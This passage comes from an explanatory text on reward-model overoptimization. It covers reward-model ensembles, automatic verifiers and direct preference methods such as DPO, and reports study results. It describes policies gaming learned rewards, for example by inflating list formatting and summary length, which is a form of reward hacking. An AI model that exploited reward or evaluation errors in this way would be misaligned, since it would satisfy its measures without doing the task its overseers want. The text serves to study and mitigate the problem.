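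The example from "Watching the run and deciding when to stop" shows how the rules differ. Three reward models scored one response at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another at 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0.

| Rule | Consistent scores | Scattered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.0 | 1.75 |

The average favors the response with scattered scores, while both cautious rules favor the one on which the reward models agree.

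With best-of-N sampling, the cautious rules showed no overoptimization up to N = 12,500. The ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold reward.

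Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preferences. They also varied the random seed used in pretraining, which made the reward models disagree more on unfamiliar responses. Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N won 90% of comparisons against the supervised policy when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

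But every member of an ensemble can make the same mistake. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after PPO roughly half of the policy's responses were, with the ensemble as well as with three of its five members. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. The problem didn't show up in the spread of scores, because all the reward models extended the same pattern to responses unlike anything in their training data.

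*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) built an ensemble that needs less compute by giving one reward model three output layers, and got about the same gold reward under PPO as with three separate models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the members' errors average out to zero, training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the gold reward as the ensemble grows. Averaging does not remove errors that all members share, so if all five reward models overrate lists by 1 point, their average does too.

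Their theory also offers a way to test an ensemble before another PPO run. A team can sample responses from the starting policy, weight each by e^(r/β), where r is the ensemble's score, and compare the weighted average of the judge's scores with the plain average. The difference estimates the true gain of an ideally trained policy. When β is low, however, a few responses carry nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

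An ensemble trained only on general chat would be a poor repair for the invented run. None of its members would have been trained on insurance questions, so they might all make the same mistakes.

### Adding automatic verifiers

Shen, Liu and colleagues combined verifiers, which are programs that check responses, with learned reward models and tracked how long each kind of reward kept improving the policy:

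| Source of the reward | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Program that checks the response | The end of training |
| Reward model that sees the correct answer | About step 2,800 |
| Reward model without the correct answer | About step 2,100, then declined |

The sources scored different kinds of task, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. The researchers used the pattern to order the training, starting with coding prompts, then adding math and finally everything else. This ordering and the selected prompts together raised the larger policy's score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. Annotators also noticed more problems with how code was displayed, which a test of whether code runs would not catch.

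Verifiers can fail too. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compared a rule-based reward with a learned reward model on questions from math and other subjects. As training continued, the policy trained with the rules fluctuated in performance and eventually got worse, while the one trained with the reward model kept improving. The rules may have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Before relying on a verifier, a team can have people check a sample of the responses it rejects as well as those it accepts.

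In a mixed run, verifiers protect only the prompts they can score. In the insurance example, a verifier could check a premium calculation, but not whether an explanation of a policy's exclusions is clear.

### Switching to direct preference methods

Switching to a direct preference method such as DPO removes the mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training, but not overoptimization. The mismatch disappears because the policy generates no new responses during training and the trainer computes all the probabilities.

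*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL restraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the curves well. With weak KL restraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest policy trained with it showed little or none.

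The decline can happen because the loss compares only responses that appear in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and the data contain one comparison won by A and one won by B. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 49% each or 1% each with the remaining 98% on a third response, C. No comparison includes C, so the loss does not penalize the policy for making it likely.

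A team that switches therefore still needs a judge and saved checkpoints, including several from the first pass over the data. Training statistics can't replace these. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones predicted the win rate among policies of the same size. Penalizing length also didn't prevent the decline.
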